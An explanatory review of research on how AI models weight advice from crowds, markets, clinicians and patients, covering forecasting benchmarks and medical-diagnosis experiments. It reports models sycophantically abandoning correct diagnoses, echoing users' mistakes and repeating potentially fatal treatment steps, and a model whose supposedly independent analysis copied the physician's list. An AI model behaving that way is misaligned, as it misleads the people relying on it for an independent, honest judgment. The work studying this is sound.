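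The first version of the paper, from April 2026, scored forecasts by subtracting the average error in percentage points from 100. On the questions with a crowd estimate, the agent scored 87.0 without seeing the estimate, and the crowd alone scored 90.6. The agent scored 94.8 when it saw the estimate and when a final step adjusted its probabilities to match past outcomes. Without that adjustment, the crowd estimate raised the agent's overall score by 1.7 points, although half of the overall score came from questions that had no crowd estimate.

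The agent may have seen some market prices even in the first condition, because one of its tools could return past prices from two of the markets. This probably made little difference, since a version without the specialised data tools scored 87.8.

A bigger problem is that this scoring method rewards exaggeration. Suppose the market price is 90% and the true probability is also 90%. A forecaster who repeats the 90% scores 82 on average, while one who says 100% scores 90. A system can therefore beat the market without any extra information, by moving every price closer to 0% or 100%.

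A later revision of the paper bases the index on squared error, which removes most of this incentive. On the revised index, the crowd alone scored 81.5 and the agent with the crowd estimate scored 83.8, equivalent to Brier scores of 0.034 and 0.026. The agent's lead over the crowd was no longer statistically significant.

Murphy also tried using the crowd estimate more formally, as the starting probability in Bayes' rule. A model rated how typical each set of search results would be if the event were going to happen and if it weren't, and the ratio of the two ratings updated the odds. On 80 questions, some of which started at 50% because they had no crowd estimate, the starting probabilities scored 63.1, the best Bayesian version scored 65.7, and the agent's informal judgment scored 70.4 on the same evidence. The best Bayesian version also had to shrink each update to 35% of its calculated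 size, which makes sense if many of the search results repeated each other.

In another experiment, the agent forecast each question five times, and a formula pulled the average toward the crowd estimate when the five forecasts disagreed. The best amount of extra pull was zero. The agent had seen the crowd estimate before making each forecast, so this may be another case of using the same advice twice.

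### Why copying a price scores well and adds nothing

If a market price is the best available probability, any move away from it worsens the expected Brier score by the square of the distance moved. A model with no information beyond the price should therefore copy it. The model will get a good score, but someone who already knows the price will learn nothing from the answer.

The results on liquid markets show that a less accurate forecast can be more useful to someone who already has the market price. A model that copied the price would have scored 0.111, well below the AIA Forecaster's 0.126 (lower is better). But averaging that copy with the price would leave the score at 0.111, while combining the AIA Forecaster's forecast with the price lowered it to 0.106.

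The same applies when the advice comes from a user. A model that adopts a very good forecaster's estimates will be accurate, but that forecaster will gain nothing by asking it.

Copying also makes benchmarks harder to interpret. On the ForecastBench leaderboard of 20 April 2026, which Murphy reproduces, Gemini 3 Pro, which had the crowd's forecast but couldn't search the web, scored 67.8, the same as Grok 4.20, which could search. Anyone using that ranking to choose a model for questions without a market, such as whether a supplier will deliver on time, could be badly misled. On the market questions in the April version of Murphy's paper, none of the four leading outside systems significantly beat the crowd estimate they were given, and Grok did significantly worse.

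Some systems would have scored better by copying the market price they were given. Alur and colleagues point out that the best overall system in ForecastBench's original results scored 0.109 on market questions with the price in its prompt, while the price alone scored 0.096 (lower is better).

Alur and colleagues also warn that giving a system the market price can hide the value of web search, because the price already reflects much of the news. The effect was small in their own results, where search improved their system's score by 0.031 without the price and by 0.028 with it.

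### Scoring a forecaster's edge over the crowd

One remedy is to score each forecast relative to the market price. For market questions, ForecastBench subtracts the price's squared error from the forecaster's, then adds a constant. A forecaster who copied every price would score that constant, whichever questions they answered. This makes comparisons fairer between systems that answered different questions, because choosing easy ones gives no advantage.

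But when two systems answer the same questions, the adjustment changes both scores equally, so their ranking stays the same. On the liquid markets, a system that copied the market's forecast would still rank above the AIA Forecaster.

Prophet Arena also measures what a model's forecasts would earn. For each market, an imaginary bettor spends $1 on whichever side has the higher expected return under the model's forecast. If "yes" costs 40 cents, "no" costs 62 cents, and the model's forecast is 45%, the bettor buys 2.5 "yes" contracts, which pay $2.50 if the event happens. No model broke even. GPT-5's forecasts returned 94 cents per dollar on average, and the other four models' returned 81 to 91 cents. Forecasts that copied the market price returned 90 cents, so GPT-5 may have had a small edge, but the difference was within the margin of error.

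This measure gives no credit for copying, but it is noisy. The bettor spends the whole dollar whether the model disagrees with the price by one point or thirty. If the market price implies 97% and a cautious model forecasts 90%, the bettor spends the dollar on "no" contracts at about 3 cents each. A few such long shots can determine a model's average return.

A better test of whether a model adds information is to fit a weighted average of the market price and the forecasts the model made without seeing that price. If the price gets all the weight, the model has added nothing. The AIA Forecaster got a weight of 0.33 on liquid markets, so its forecasts contained information that the price lacked, or at least had different errors.

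### How accurate models are compared with people

How much weight a model should give a human forecast depends on how accurate the model is compared with human forecasters. The strongest human benchmark is superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments.

Alur and colleagues reported in November 2025 that their system performed about as well as superforecasters. On 498 ForecastBench questions, it had a Brier score of 0.108, compared with 0.111 for the superforecasters' median and 0.145 for the median of a public survey. The system made its forecasts after many of the events had happened, using searches meant to exclude later news. About 1.65% of the search results still contained later information, but pessimistic corrections for this changed the score by less than 1%. In a small live test on 64 markets, where no leak was possible, the system scored 0.100, compared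 with 0.111 for the market price, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Superforecasters were still ahead of AI systems on the April 2026 leaderboard. Their median score on its adjusted index was 70.9, while the best AI system, from the company Cassi, scored 67.9. Murphy's agent scored 71.0, but on different questions. Newer models released since April 2026 may have closed the gap.

Models forecast much less accurately without web search. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) gave four Claude models only the text of questions from the prediction market Polymarket. On events after their training data ended, the models scored 0.183 to 0.192, where lower is better. Always giving the overall share of "yes" outcomes as the probability would have scored 0.216. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) tested 15 models without search and found them substantially less accurate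 than a prediction market, even when the market price was taken from the date each model's training data ended. In Alur and colleagues' live test, removing search worsened the system's score from 0.100 to 0.361, which is worse than always saying 50%. A model that hasn't searched should therefore give more weight to the estimate of a user who has read the news.

The leaderboard scores correspond to adjusted Brier scores of about 0.085 for the superforecasters and 0.103 for the best system. If their forecasts typically differ by 20 to 30 percentage points, the system should give the superforecasters' median a weight of about 0.6 to 0.7. By the same calculation, the AIA Forecaster should give the public's median a weight between 0.03 and 0.3. These figures are rough because the difference between forecasts is assumed and the superforecasters and Cassi's system answered different sets of questions.

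### A crowd is not a user

Even the public's median is usually a much better forecast than one member of the public would give. ForecastBench's survey had about 49 responses per question, so many individual errors cancelled out. The mean of those responses scored 0.159. The average respondent must have scored worse, because the average Brier score of a group's members equals the score of their mean forecast plus the average squared distance between their forecasts and that mean. If forecasts typically differ from the mean by 20 percentage points, the average member scores 0.04 worse than the mean forecast.

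The liquid markets give an idea of how much this matters for the weight. Suppose a user's guess is the market price plus a random error unrelated to the outcome or to the model's forecast, and the model hasn't seen the price:

| Typical distance of the user's guess from the price | Best weight on the guess |
|---|---|
| 0 points (the user quotes the price) | 0.67 |
| 10 points | 0.55 |
| 20 points | 0.35 |
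| 30 points | 0.22 |

A user's "about 40%" could therefore deserve a weight of 0.67 if it is a price they have just looked up, or 0.22 if it is a vague impression of what people think. If the model can look up the price itself, the impression deserves no weight, because it contains only the price and noise.

Real use differs from this example because some users know things the market doesn't, and private questions usually have no market price. Crowds and markets also have track records, which a single user rarely supplies, and traders lose money when they are wrong.

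The prompts are also unlike a conversation in which a person says what they think and waits for a reply. Schoenegger and colleagues told the models that a crowd is hard to beat, and Prophet Arena presents prices as market data. These tests therefore can't show how much a model would change its forecast to please someone.

A researcher could run a more direct test with ForecastBench's surveys by presenting each individual response to a model as the user's own view, then comparing the revised forecasts with the model's blind forecasts and with the outcomes. Repeating the test with the crowd's median, presented in the same words, would show whether the model gives one person's forecast less weight than the median of fifty.

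## Simulated cases in which the model sees a clinician's diagnosis

A forecaster can give a model a number, but a doctor is more likely to give it a suspected diagnosis or a short list of them. Suppose the doctor suspects leukemia and the model would have said pernicious anemia on its own. No diagnosis lies halfway between the two, so we can't calculate a weight of advice, which depends on the distances between estimates.

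Researchers use two other measures. One is overlap, the share of the clinician's suggestions that also appear in the model's differential diagnosis, its ranked list of conditions that could explain the case. A model will share some items with the clinician even when blind to their list, because both have read the same case. The increase in overlap above this blind level therefore measures the clinician's influence. If a model lists three of the clinician's six conditions when blind and five after seeing them, the clinician's list accounts for two of the five.

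*Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* applies similar reasoning to models' mistakes. A third of a model's errors would match the patient's wrong self-diagnosis by chance, but in six older models, 47 to 81% did.

The other measure is the model's accuracy with good input from the clinician, bad input and no input. Accuracy is needed because overlap shows that the model moved toward the clinician, but not whether the move helped.

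### Sixty-one published cases

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, applied both measures to 61 case records from the New England Journal of Medicine. They tested eight models in 21 configurations, which differed mainly in how much the model reasoned before answering. They ran each configuration on every case 20 times under each of three conditions.

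In the blind condition, the model saw only the patient's history, examination and test results. In the expert condition, it also saw a list of possible diagnoses and recommended next steps, drawn from the published discussion of the case. This list always contained the true diagnosis. In the misleading condition, the researchers deleted the true diagnosis from the list and replaced the next steps with ones an inexperienced doctor might suggest.

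In one case, the patient had pernicious anemia. The expert's list had six entries, including pernicious anemia, viral infections and blood cancers, and the next steps included a vitamin B12 test. The misleading version left out pernicious anemia but gave no argument against it. It kept the other five entries and recommended high-dose steroids, antibiotics, a full-body scan and sending the patient home with iron tablets.

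The model was told to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician, but the share of runs in which its list had at least three conditions in common with the expert's still rose from 65.8% to 93.5%. For next steps, the share rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. A second model, GPT-5.1, compared the lists and agreed closely with a doctor who checked a sample.

For the diagnoses, GPT-5.1 read only the part of the reply that the model presented as its independent analysis, but for the next steps it read the whole reply. The model was also told to give a combined plan that labelled which ideas came from the clinician, so some of the overlap in next steps may have been the model openly agreeing with the clinician.

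### What good and bad input did to accuracy

With the expert's input, the true diagnosis appeared on the model's list more often in all 21 configurations, by 20.4 percentage points on average. With misleading input, it appeared 5.4 points less often on average, and the drop was statistically significant in 14 configurations. The averages hide large differences between models:

| Model | True diagnosis listed, blind | With expert input | With misleading input |
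|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57% | 92% | 27% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45% | 87% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 90% | 67% |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 75% | 96% | 65% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 83% | 97% | 81% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning | 79% | 88% | 79% |

When GPT-4o saw the clinician's diagnosis, its accuracy fell by 29.8 points, to less than half of what it was without it. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy barely changed. More reasoning reduced the effect on GPT-5 and Qwen3 but made no consistent difference for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

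The researchers constructed these misleading lists, but they also gave GPT-4o lists that practising doctors had written in an earlier trial. Nine doctors had missed the diagnosis in one of that trial's six cases. GPT-4o found it in 90% of runs without a list and in 2% of runs with one of those nine doctors' lists. In three other cases that some doctors had missed, GPT-4o found the diagnosis every time, with or without their lists.

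Some models may have seen the published cases during training, which could make them harder to mislead. Lopez and colleagues write that no model did significantly better on cases published before its training data ended, but their supplementary results include significant differences for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the older cases, the model without extended reasoning listed the true diagnosis in 75% of blind runs and 76% of runs with misleading input. On the newer cases, its rate fell from 66% in blind runs to 58.5% with misleading input. The small average drop for this model may understate how easily a doctor could mislead it about a new patient.

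### Why part of the gain is an echo

The expert's list always contained the true diagnosis, so a model could include it by copying the whole list without understanding the case. The 20.4-point gain therefore doesn't show that the expert made the models reason better.

The overlap figures suggest that some models copied a lot. In the version of Qwen3 80B that doesn't reason before answering, overlap with the expert's diagnoses rose by 48.5 points, or almost three more items per run on a six-item list. The true diagnosis appeared 44 points more often, which accounts for less than half an item per run. The other items, about two and a half per run, were wrong diagnoses that were also on the expert's list.

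A model may also recognise a diagnosis it wouldn't have thought of. In *ROUNDS*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 1,035 cases with and without multiple-choice options. The models averaged 76.9% with options and 57.0% without. Guessing and differences in scoring explain some of that gap, but a list that contains the answer can evidently help even when nobody vouches for any item on it.

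Lopez and colleagues also checked how often the model ranked the true diagnosis first. This is harder to do by copying, because the model has to choose among the items. Expert input raised this rate in all 21 configurations too, so the models did more than append the expert's items to their own, although choosing from a good list is still easier than producing one.

For a doctor who wants a second opinion, the results with misleading input matter more than the gain. A model adds little by repeating a diagnosis already on the doctor's list, much like copying a market price. If the list omits the right diagnosis, the doctor needs the model to supply it, but GPT-4o did so in only 27% of runs with such a list.

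### Accepting corrections and resisting errors

Lopez and colleagues then tested how the models responded to an argument. The researchers continued conversations from the expert condition in which the true diagnosis was on the model's list, and asked the model to pick the single most likely diagnosis. If it picked wrongly, the simulated clinician argued for the right diagnosis. If it picked correctly, the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one. In both cases, the clinician gave five supporting reasons from the case.

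| Model | Moved to the right diagnosis when wrong | Moved to the wrong diagnosis when right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 99.6% | 0.4 points |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97.0% | 3.0 points |
| Qwen3 80B, no reasoning | 93.5% | 74.6% | 18.9 points |
| Qwen3 80B, reasoning | 11.9% | 6.6% | 5.3 points |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% | 40.7 points |
| GPT-5, more reasoning | 26.3% | 6.2% | 20.1 points |

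Neither rate means much alone, because a model can accept every correction by always giving in, or resist every error by never giving in. The gap is zero in both cases, since the response doesn't depend on whether the clinician is right. GPT-4o would score nearly perfectly on a test that measured only corrections, even though its agreement is almost no evidence that the clinician is right.

More reasoning made GPT-5 less likely to change its answer, whether that answer was right or wrong. It accepted 26% of corrections instead of 86%, and it abandoned 6% of its correct answers instead of 46%. The difference between these two rates fell from 40 to 20 percentage points, so GPT-5 did not become better at distinguishing good arguments from bad ones.

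That can still be an improvement if the model is usually right to begin with. Suppose a clinician challenges every answer, as in this test, and GPT-5's rates stay the same whatever its initial accuracy:

| Accuracy before the challenge | After the challenge, no reasoning | After the challenge, more reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 60% |
| 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 80% | 61% | 80% |

A model loses less by rarely changing its answers when more of them are already correct. A large gap helps most when the model starts with more errors.

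The two rates also come from different cases. A model's errors tend to occur where the evidence is confusing, so it may reject a correction because the evidence seems to favor a different diagnosis. If reasoning also eliminates the easier errors, the remaining ones will be harder to correct, which may explain part of GPT-5's drop from 86% to 26%. A cleaner test would set the model's initial answer to be right in some runs and wrong in others, then present both the right and the wrong argument for the same case.

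Physicians who take advice from a model face the same trade-off. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), they followed 64% of correct advice when they were wrong and 35% of wrong advice when they were right.

In Lopez and colleagues' test, all the configurations except Llama switched to the suggested wrong diagnosis less often when it fitted the case poorly. GPT-4o still switched in 78.5% of runs when the suggestion was a diagnosis that no expert would have listed.

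Supporting reasons had opposite effects on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 abandoned a correct diagnosis in 45.7% of runs when the clinician gave reasons and 16.5% when they gave none. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 42.9% of runs with reasons and 73.9% without. Lopez and colleagues suggest that Claude may examine an argument critically but treat a bare assertion as authoritative, though the experiment can't confirm this.

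### Repeating harmful recommendations

The misleading input also contained bad next steps, such as sending the anemia patient home with iron tablets. Doctors rated 246 of these steps as at least mildly harmful, including 27 that could be fatal. GPT-4o recommended 78% of the potentially fatal steps in at least one of its 20 runs. GPT-5 with high reasoning recommended 26% of them, and Gemini 3 Pro with high reasoning 11%.

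These percentages include steps the models would have recommended without the clinician's input. Gemini recommended 34% of the moderately harmful steps at least once, but seeing the clinician's input raised its overlap with the clinician's harmful steps by at most half a point, so it would apparently have recommended most of those steps anyway. GPT-4o's overlap rose by 34 points, so the clinician's suggestions were a major cause of its harmful recommendations.

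One remedy is to run the model 20 times and keep only the steps that appear in more than half of the runs. On average across all configurations, this reduced the share of potentially fatal steps from 32.1% to 5.3%. It also discarded about a fifth of the helpful steps from the expert's list.

The comparison exaggerates the benefit for someone who asks once. A step with a 10% chance of appearing in any single run has an 88% chance of appearing at least once in 20 runs, so it usually counts as repeated before filtering, even though nine in ten users who ask once wouldn't see it. The filter also can't remove a mistake that the model makes consistently. After filtering, GPT-4o still recommended 30% of the potentially fatal steps.

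### Telling the model that the clinician may be wrong

Lopez and colleagues tested two changes to the prompt, separately and together, on GPT-5 without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. One change described the user as an inexperienced clinician who is highly prone to mistakes. The other added a statement from the clinician that began "I am not confident in my diagnostic reasoning for this case".

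Both changes largely removed the harm that misleading input did to the models' lists. Claude listed the true diagnosis in 70.5% of blind runs, 67.3% of runs with misleading input, and 73.0% of runs with misleading input in which the clinician also expressed doubt. The gains from expert input remained.

The changes also reduced the share of harmful steps that the models repeated in more than half of their runs. The average fell from 24.2% to 1.2% for moderately harmful steps, but only from 3.7% to 2.9% for potentially fatal ones. The test had only 27 potentially fatal steps, so each one shifts a model's percentage by almost four points. However, one of the prompts raised the share of potentially fatal steps that GPT-5 included in at least one run from 41% to 52%.

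The statement of doubt also included the instruction "don't let my reasoning affect your conclusions", so the experiment can't show whether expressing doubt alone would be enough. The models didn't fully follow the instruction, since they still benefited from the expert's list.

One reason the models could resist bad input and still use good input is that a list can include both their own diagnoses and the clinician's. Choosing a leading diagnosis doesn't allow this, and the prompts helped less on that task. They helped Claude when the input was misleading but gave GPT-5 and Gemini little or no benefit.

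The published prompts also contain an inconsistency. The example of misleading input with the added statement of doubt includes the expert's full list, with pernicious anemia on it, so the input would not have been misleading if the researchers had used that text. This is probably a copying error, since Claude's rate of 73% was far below the 90% it reached with genuine expert input.

It is safer for clinicians to ask the model for its list of diagnoses before sharing their own. Lopez and colleagues recommend this for models that tend to conform.

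### Seniority, reasons and track records

In another part of their study, Fang and colleagues varied who suggested the diagnosis. They let the model reach its own diagnosis, then told it that either experienced clinicians or medically untrained neighbours favoured a particular wrong one. Final accuracy was 5 to 38 points lower after the clinicians' suggestion, depending on the model. When GPT-5 mini switched from a correct diagnosis to a wrong one after the clinicians' suggestion, it chose the one they had suggested 88% of the time.

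The two messages also differed in other wording. When the researchers changed only the description of the source, GPT-5 mini's accuracy was 64.9% when the source was a clinician and 71.8% when it was a neighbour. That 7-point gap is about half as large as the one in the main experiment, so the other wording probably accounted for much of the original difference.

Following clinicians more than neighbours is sensible, but because the suggestion was always wrong, a model scores better on this test by ignoring everyone. Fang and colleagues partly address this with panels of five clinicians who disagree. As the number supporting the right diagnosis rose from one to four, accuracy rose at every step in all seven models.

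*AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) measured how models moved toward and away from a suggested answer on 308 multiple-choice cases. Claude Sonnet 5 switched to a medical student's answer in 3.5% of disagreements and to a specialist's in 14.4%. When a medical student suggested the correct answer, Claude's accuracy was 4 points lower than when it saw no suggestion. GPT-4o showed a similar drop. The models may have treated a student's choice as evidence against that answer, much as GPT moved away from the intern's price for the T-shirt.

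Zhu and colleagues also told each model how often it and the physician had been right on nine earlier cases. When Claude was told that it had always been right and the physician always wrong, it accepted 19% of the physician's corrections and 1% of the physician's wrong answers. When the record was reversed, it accepted 70% of corrections and 11% of wrong answers. The researchers present the rise in accepted wrong answers as a danger, but the difference between the two rates also grew, from 18 points to nearly 60.

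Claude had been told that it was wrong nine times out of nine and that the physician was right all nine times. If it believed this, it should have switched to the physician's diagnosis in nearly every disagreement, but it switched in only 17%.

A physician's reasons influenced GPT-4o much more than the physician's seniority did. When a physician contradicted it without explanation, GPT-4o accepted 20% of corrections and 1% of wrong answers. When the physician gave a supporting argument, it accepted 94% of corrections and 31% of wrong answers, even though the arguments for the wrong answers were fabricated. The gap between the two rates more than tripled, so GPT-4o could often tell a real argument from a fabricated one.

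This result is very different from the one in Lopez and colleagues' test, where GPT-4o accepted almost every argument, good or bad. They describe a model's balance between conforming and resisting as a characteristic of the model, but the contrast suggests that it also depends heavily on the task. Their cases were harder and had no answer options, and doctors had picked wrong diagnoses that were plausible. Zhu and colleagues used exam questions, and GPT-4o itself wrote the false arguments.

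How often GPT-4o gives in to senior doctors also depends on how they apply pressure, so no single figure describes it. In *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a simulated chief of medicine challenged GPT-4o three times, adapting each message to the model's last answer, and GPT-4o ended up abandoning 96% of its correct answers. When Zhu and colleagues had a senior physician repeat the same objection ten times without naming an alternative, GPT-4o changed only 8% of its correct answers at any point.

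### Patients who suggest their own diagnosis

Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *The Patient Is Always Right?*, tested nine models on 1,391 cases in which the suggested diagnosis came from a simulated patient rather than a clinician. After the model listed possible diagnoses, the patient stated a belief about the diagnosis and repeated it over three turns without adding symptoms. The belief was either a wrong diagnosis close to the correct one, an unrelated disease, or an invented disease such as "Avernex syndrome".

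The models adopted the close but wrong diagnosis as their leading one in 32% of conversations on average. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 11% and GPT-5.6 Luna in 16%. Claude never adopted an invented disease and Luna rarely did, but Gemma 3 27B did so half the time. A patient's belief in a disease that doesn't exist doesn't seem to count as evidence.

The rate at which a model adopts the patient's diagnosis understates the patient's influence. Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of the conversations about a close but wrong diagnosis, usually to a third condition that neither it nor the patient had put first. A measure of overlap would miss these changes, but they show up in accuracy, which fell by about 12 points for both Claude and Luna on the exam-style cases.

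When a patient expressed doubt without naming a disease, the models changed their leading diagnosis in 65% of conversations. Many changes were therefore a response to the disagreement itself rather than to the patient's suggestion.

The most persuasive simulated patients claimed to have a rare disease that doctors had dismissed for years. The models adopted this belief in 43% of conversations. Manoranjan and colleagues count every such change as sycophancy because the patient reported no new symptoms, but a long history of unsuccessful consultations could be relevant to a real diagnosis. It could justify reconsidering the first answer, though not diagnosing an invented disease.

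Medical training seems to have made Gemma 3 less easily swayed by patients. MedGemma 27B, a medical version of the model, changed its leading diagnosis in 48% of conversations about a close but wrong diagnosis, compared with 79% for the original. In Fang and colleagues' test, however, MedGemma 27B dropped its correct diagnosis in 38% of all cases after clinicians suggested a wrong one, and in under 2% after neighbours did. Medical training may lead a model to give less weight to patients' suggestions and more to doctors'. Testing this would require giving both versions of Gemma the same suggestions from patients and from doctors.

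Patients can also influence a model by asking a question that assumes a belief rather than stating it. Physicians who reviewed answers to real patients' questions for *MedRedFlag* (2026) found that when someone asked about lymphoma, for example, models tended to discuss lymphoma without first addressing whether the symptoms pointed to it. When GPT-5 did challenge a false assumption, the correction was sometimes easy to miss. In three of the ten such answers they examined, it took up no more than 5% of the text.

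## Trials with human users and the loss of an independent second opinion

Nobody acted on the models' answers in the simulated cases, whereas a real user compares the reply with their own estimate and then decides. The user's estimate can therefore count twice, once when the model moves toward it and again when the user weighs the reply against it.

### The arithmetic of a team

In the building permit example, if a user and a model are each typically off by 10 days and their errors are unrelated, averaging their blind estimates could reduce the typical error to 7.1 days.

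Now suppose the model sees the user's estimate and moves halfway toward it. The user doesn't know this and averages the reply with their own number. If the user says 80 days and the model would have said 60, the model replies 70 and the user settles on 75. The user's view makes up 75% of the final estimate, 50% directly and 25% through the model's reply. The typical error is 7.9 days.

That loss of accuracy is small, but the effect on the user's confidence can be much larger. The user sees a disagreement of 10 days when the real one was 20. Over many questions, the typical gap shrinks from 14.1 days to 7.1. A user who assumed the two estimates were independent and equally good would infer from this smaller gap that each is typically off by 5 days and their average by 3.5. The average is actually off by more than twice that. Users can't see the shared evidence here, and people barely allowed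 for it even in the experiment with the tennis scouts, where it was obvious.

*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) treats this kind of loss as a rise in error correlation. In the permit example, the correlation between the user's error and the error in the model's reply rises from 0 to 0.71.

The damage depends on what the user does with the reply:

| Model's weight on the user's estimate | Typical gap the user sees | Typical error if the user averages | Typical error if the user adopts the reply |
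|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.1 days | 7.1 days | 10.0 days |
| 0.2 | 11.3 days | 7.2 days | 8.2 days |
| 0.5 | 7.1 days | 7.9 days | 7.1 days |
| 0.83 | 2.4 days | 9.2 days | 8.5 days |
| 1 | 0 days | 10.0 days | 10.0 days |

If the model weights the user's estimate well, here at 0.5, and the user adopts the reply as final, the typical error is 7.1 days, the same as for a plain average of the blind estimates. But a user who expects a second opinion will probably combine the reply with their own estimate. If they give the reply a weight of 0.39, the average in human experiments, their own estimate makes up about 80% of the result and the typical error rises to 8.3 days.

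Nothing is lost either if the user knows the model's weight and can undo it:

blind estimate = (reply − weight × user's estimate) / (1 − weight)

For the bill that the user put at 40% and the model at 45%, a weight of five sixths on the user's estimate gives the model's original 70%. But a small error in the weight changes the result a lot. A user who thought the weight was 0.8 would get 65%, and one who thought it was 0.9 would get 90%. If the weight is 1, the original estimate can't be recovered. A user is unlikely to know the weight, because it changes with the source, distance and timing of the suggestion, as it did for the T-shirt prices.

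The model could save the user this trouble by giving its blind estimate next to the revised one, but only if the blind estimate is what the model would have produced without the user's number.

### Seventy physicians and GPT-4

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested a system that was supposed to work this way. In an earlier trial, access to ordinary GPT-4 hadn't significantly improved physicians' diagnoses, even though GPT-4 alone did better than the physicians who used it. Everett and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case independently, then show a table comparing its diagnoses with the physician's, criticise both and invite discussion.

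The 70 participants were US physicians, nearly all of them internists. In a one-hour session, each worked through up to six written cases based on real patients. The researchers randomly assigned sessions to one of two orders:

- AI first (27 physicians, 108 cases): the physician pasted in the case and read the model's analysis before answering.
- AI second (43 physicians, 146 cases): the physician answered with the help of ordinary references such as PubMed, then pasted in the case together with those answers, and could revise them after reading the reply.

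Graders scored each answer on a 19-point scale without knowing where it came from. Physicians averaged 75% without AI, 82% with AI second and 85% with AI first. The model alone averaged 87%. The 3-percentage-point difference between the two orders was not significant, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 percentage points.

Physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 percentage points higher than those who saw it second on the final diagnosis and next steps, which Everett and colleagues call clinically actionable. The evidence for this advantage is modest, because the 95% confidence interval ran from 1 to 16 points and this was one of four secondary outcomes. These decisions account for only 4 of the 19 available points, which helps explain why the overall scores were so close. Seeing the AI second still helped, as physicians' scores on these decisions rose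 in 52 cases and fell in 12.

The model had been instructed to finish its own analysis "BEFORE making any consideration of the physician's input information", but the person running the sessions noticed that its "independent" analysis often resembled what the physician had just pasted in. The researchers then compared a sample of 29 analyses from each group with the physicians' initial lists. The model's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of the AI-second sample, where it had seen the physician's list, and in 3% of the AI-first sample, where it hadn't. For next steps, overlap was complete in 52% of the AI-second sample and 24% of the AI-first sample.

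That is 14 of 29 lists against 1 of 29. The difference would be too large to put down to chance if the 58 analyses were independent, but they weren't fully independent because they all came from two of the six cases. The researchers also hadn't planned the comparison, and they used GPT-4o to judge whether two diagnoses matched. The 2026 journal version, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, describes the whole trial as exploratory. The size of the effect is therefore very uncertain, but its direction is believable because Lopez and colleagues found an effect in the same direction in 61 other cases.

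The overlap doesn't show that the model's analysis got worse. The model listed five diagnoses and the physician three, so it could include all of the physician's and still add two of its own. The researchers scored the model's unaided answers only in the AI-first group, so nobody can tell whether the copied items replaced better ones. The AI-first advantage on actionable decisions could also have come from physicians relying more on a model that was more accurate than they were.

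The comparison table is a more serious problem. It labelled each diagnosis as coming from the clinician, the AI or both. "Both" should mean that the two reached the same diagnosis independently, but in the AI-second group the model may have repeated a diagnosis it had read in the physician's list. Nearly all the physicians in each group agreed afterward that seeing the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence in their diagnoses. For those who saw the AI second, some of that added confidence may have come from the model repeating their own diagnoses.

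### Users' mistakes in the model's advice

*The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) traces such mistakes from the user to the model and back. Sixty people with little experience of chatbots ranked items by their usefulness for survival in an imagined emergency, discussed the problem with GPT-4o, and then gave a final ranking. The researchers compared the top six items at each stage with an expert ranking.

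Participants' initial lists contained an average of 2.2 wrong items, meaning items that weren't on the experts' list. Each additional wrong item in a participant's list was associated with 0.26 more wrong items in GPT-4o's advice. When the advice repeated more of the participant's wrong items, the final ranking tended to be less accurate.

GPT-4o always saw a user's list before ranking the items, so the experiment can't show how many of the shared mistakes it would have made without it. Some wrong items probably look useful to both people and models, and a difficult scenario would lead both to make more mistakes.

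Halfway through, all participants watched a video about AI that warned of sycophancy. One group then learned general prompting techniques, and the other learned to leave their own assumptions out of prompts and to ask for criticism. The second kind of training didn't significantly reduce how many wrong items the model repeated, but it made the model much less likely to give a wrong item the same rank the user had. Even users who know about the problem seem to have trouble preventing it when the conversation includes their own ranking.

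### When people follow the AI

Showing the AI's answer first keeps it independent of the user's, but it may sway the user. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, measured this risk with 19 veterinary radiologists and an image-reading AI. The radiologists looked at X-rays of 40 dogs and decided which of 33 findings each dog showed. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's assessment immediately, and the other eight recorded a provisional answer before seeing it.

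The AI marked a finding with a red triangle when its confidence reached 60%. Findings just above and just below that threshold are about equally likely to be real, so a jump in radiologists' answers at 60% shows the triangle's influence. The jump was 24 percentage points for radiologists who saw the AI's output immediately and 11 for those who gave an answer before seeing it.

Answering first kept the radiologists' initial judgments independent of the AI, but it also made them unlikely to change their answers afterward. They revised only 70 of 10,560 provisional answers, about 5% of those on which they and the AI disagreed. The AI was more accurate, with 94% of findings correct, compared with 90% for this group and 91% for the group that saw the AI's answers immediately.

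On the findings with the most reliable reference answers, when the AI was right, radiologists who saw its answer immediately were correct 96% of the time, and those who gave their own answer first were correct 94% of the time. When the AI was wrong, the figures were 62% and 66%. If those rates hold, seeing the AI immediately gives better average accuracy whenever the AI is right on more than two thirds of findings. The differences are small compared with their margins of error, but the calculation explains how a workflow can reduce independence and still improve average accuracy. It may also explain why, according to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, a meta-analysis of 52 healthcare studies by Liu and colleagues found that clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one party handed over to the other.

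*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimates on the screen. They gave the AI's estimates almost as much weight as their own earlier ones, and somewhat more when they were short of time. Their accuracy improved overall, but in about 7% of consultations they changed a correct estimate to a wrong one after bad advice.

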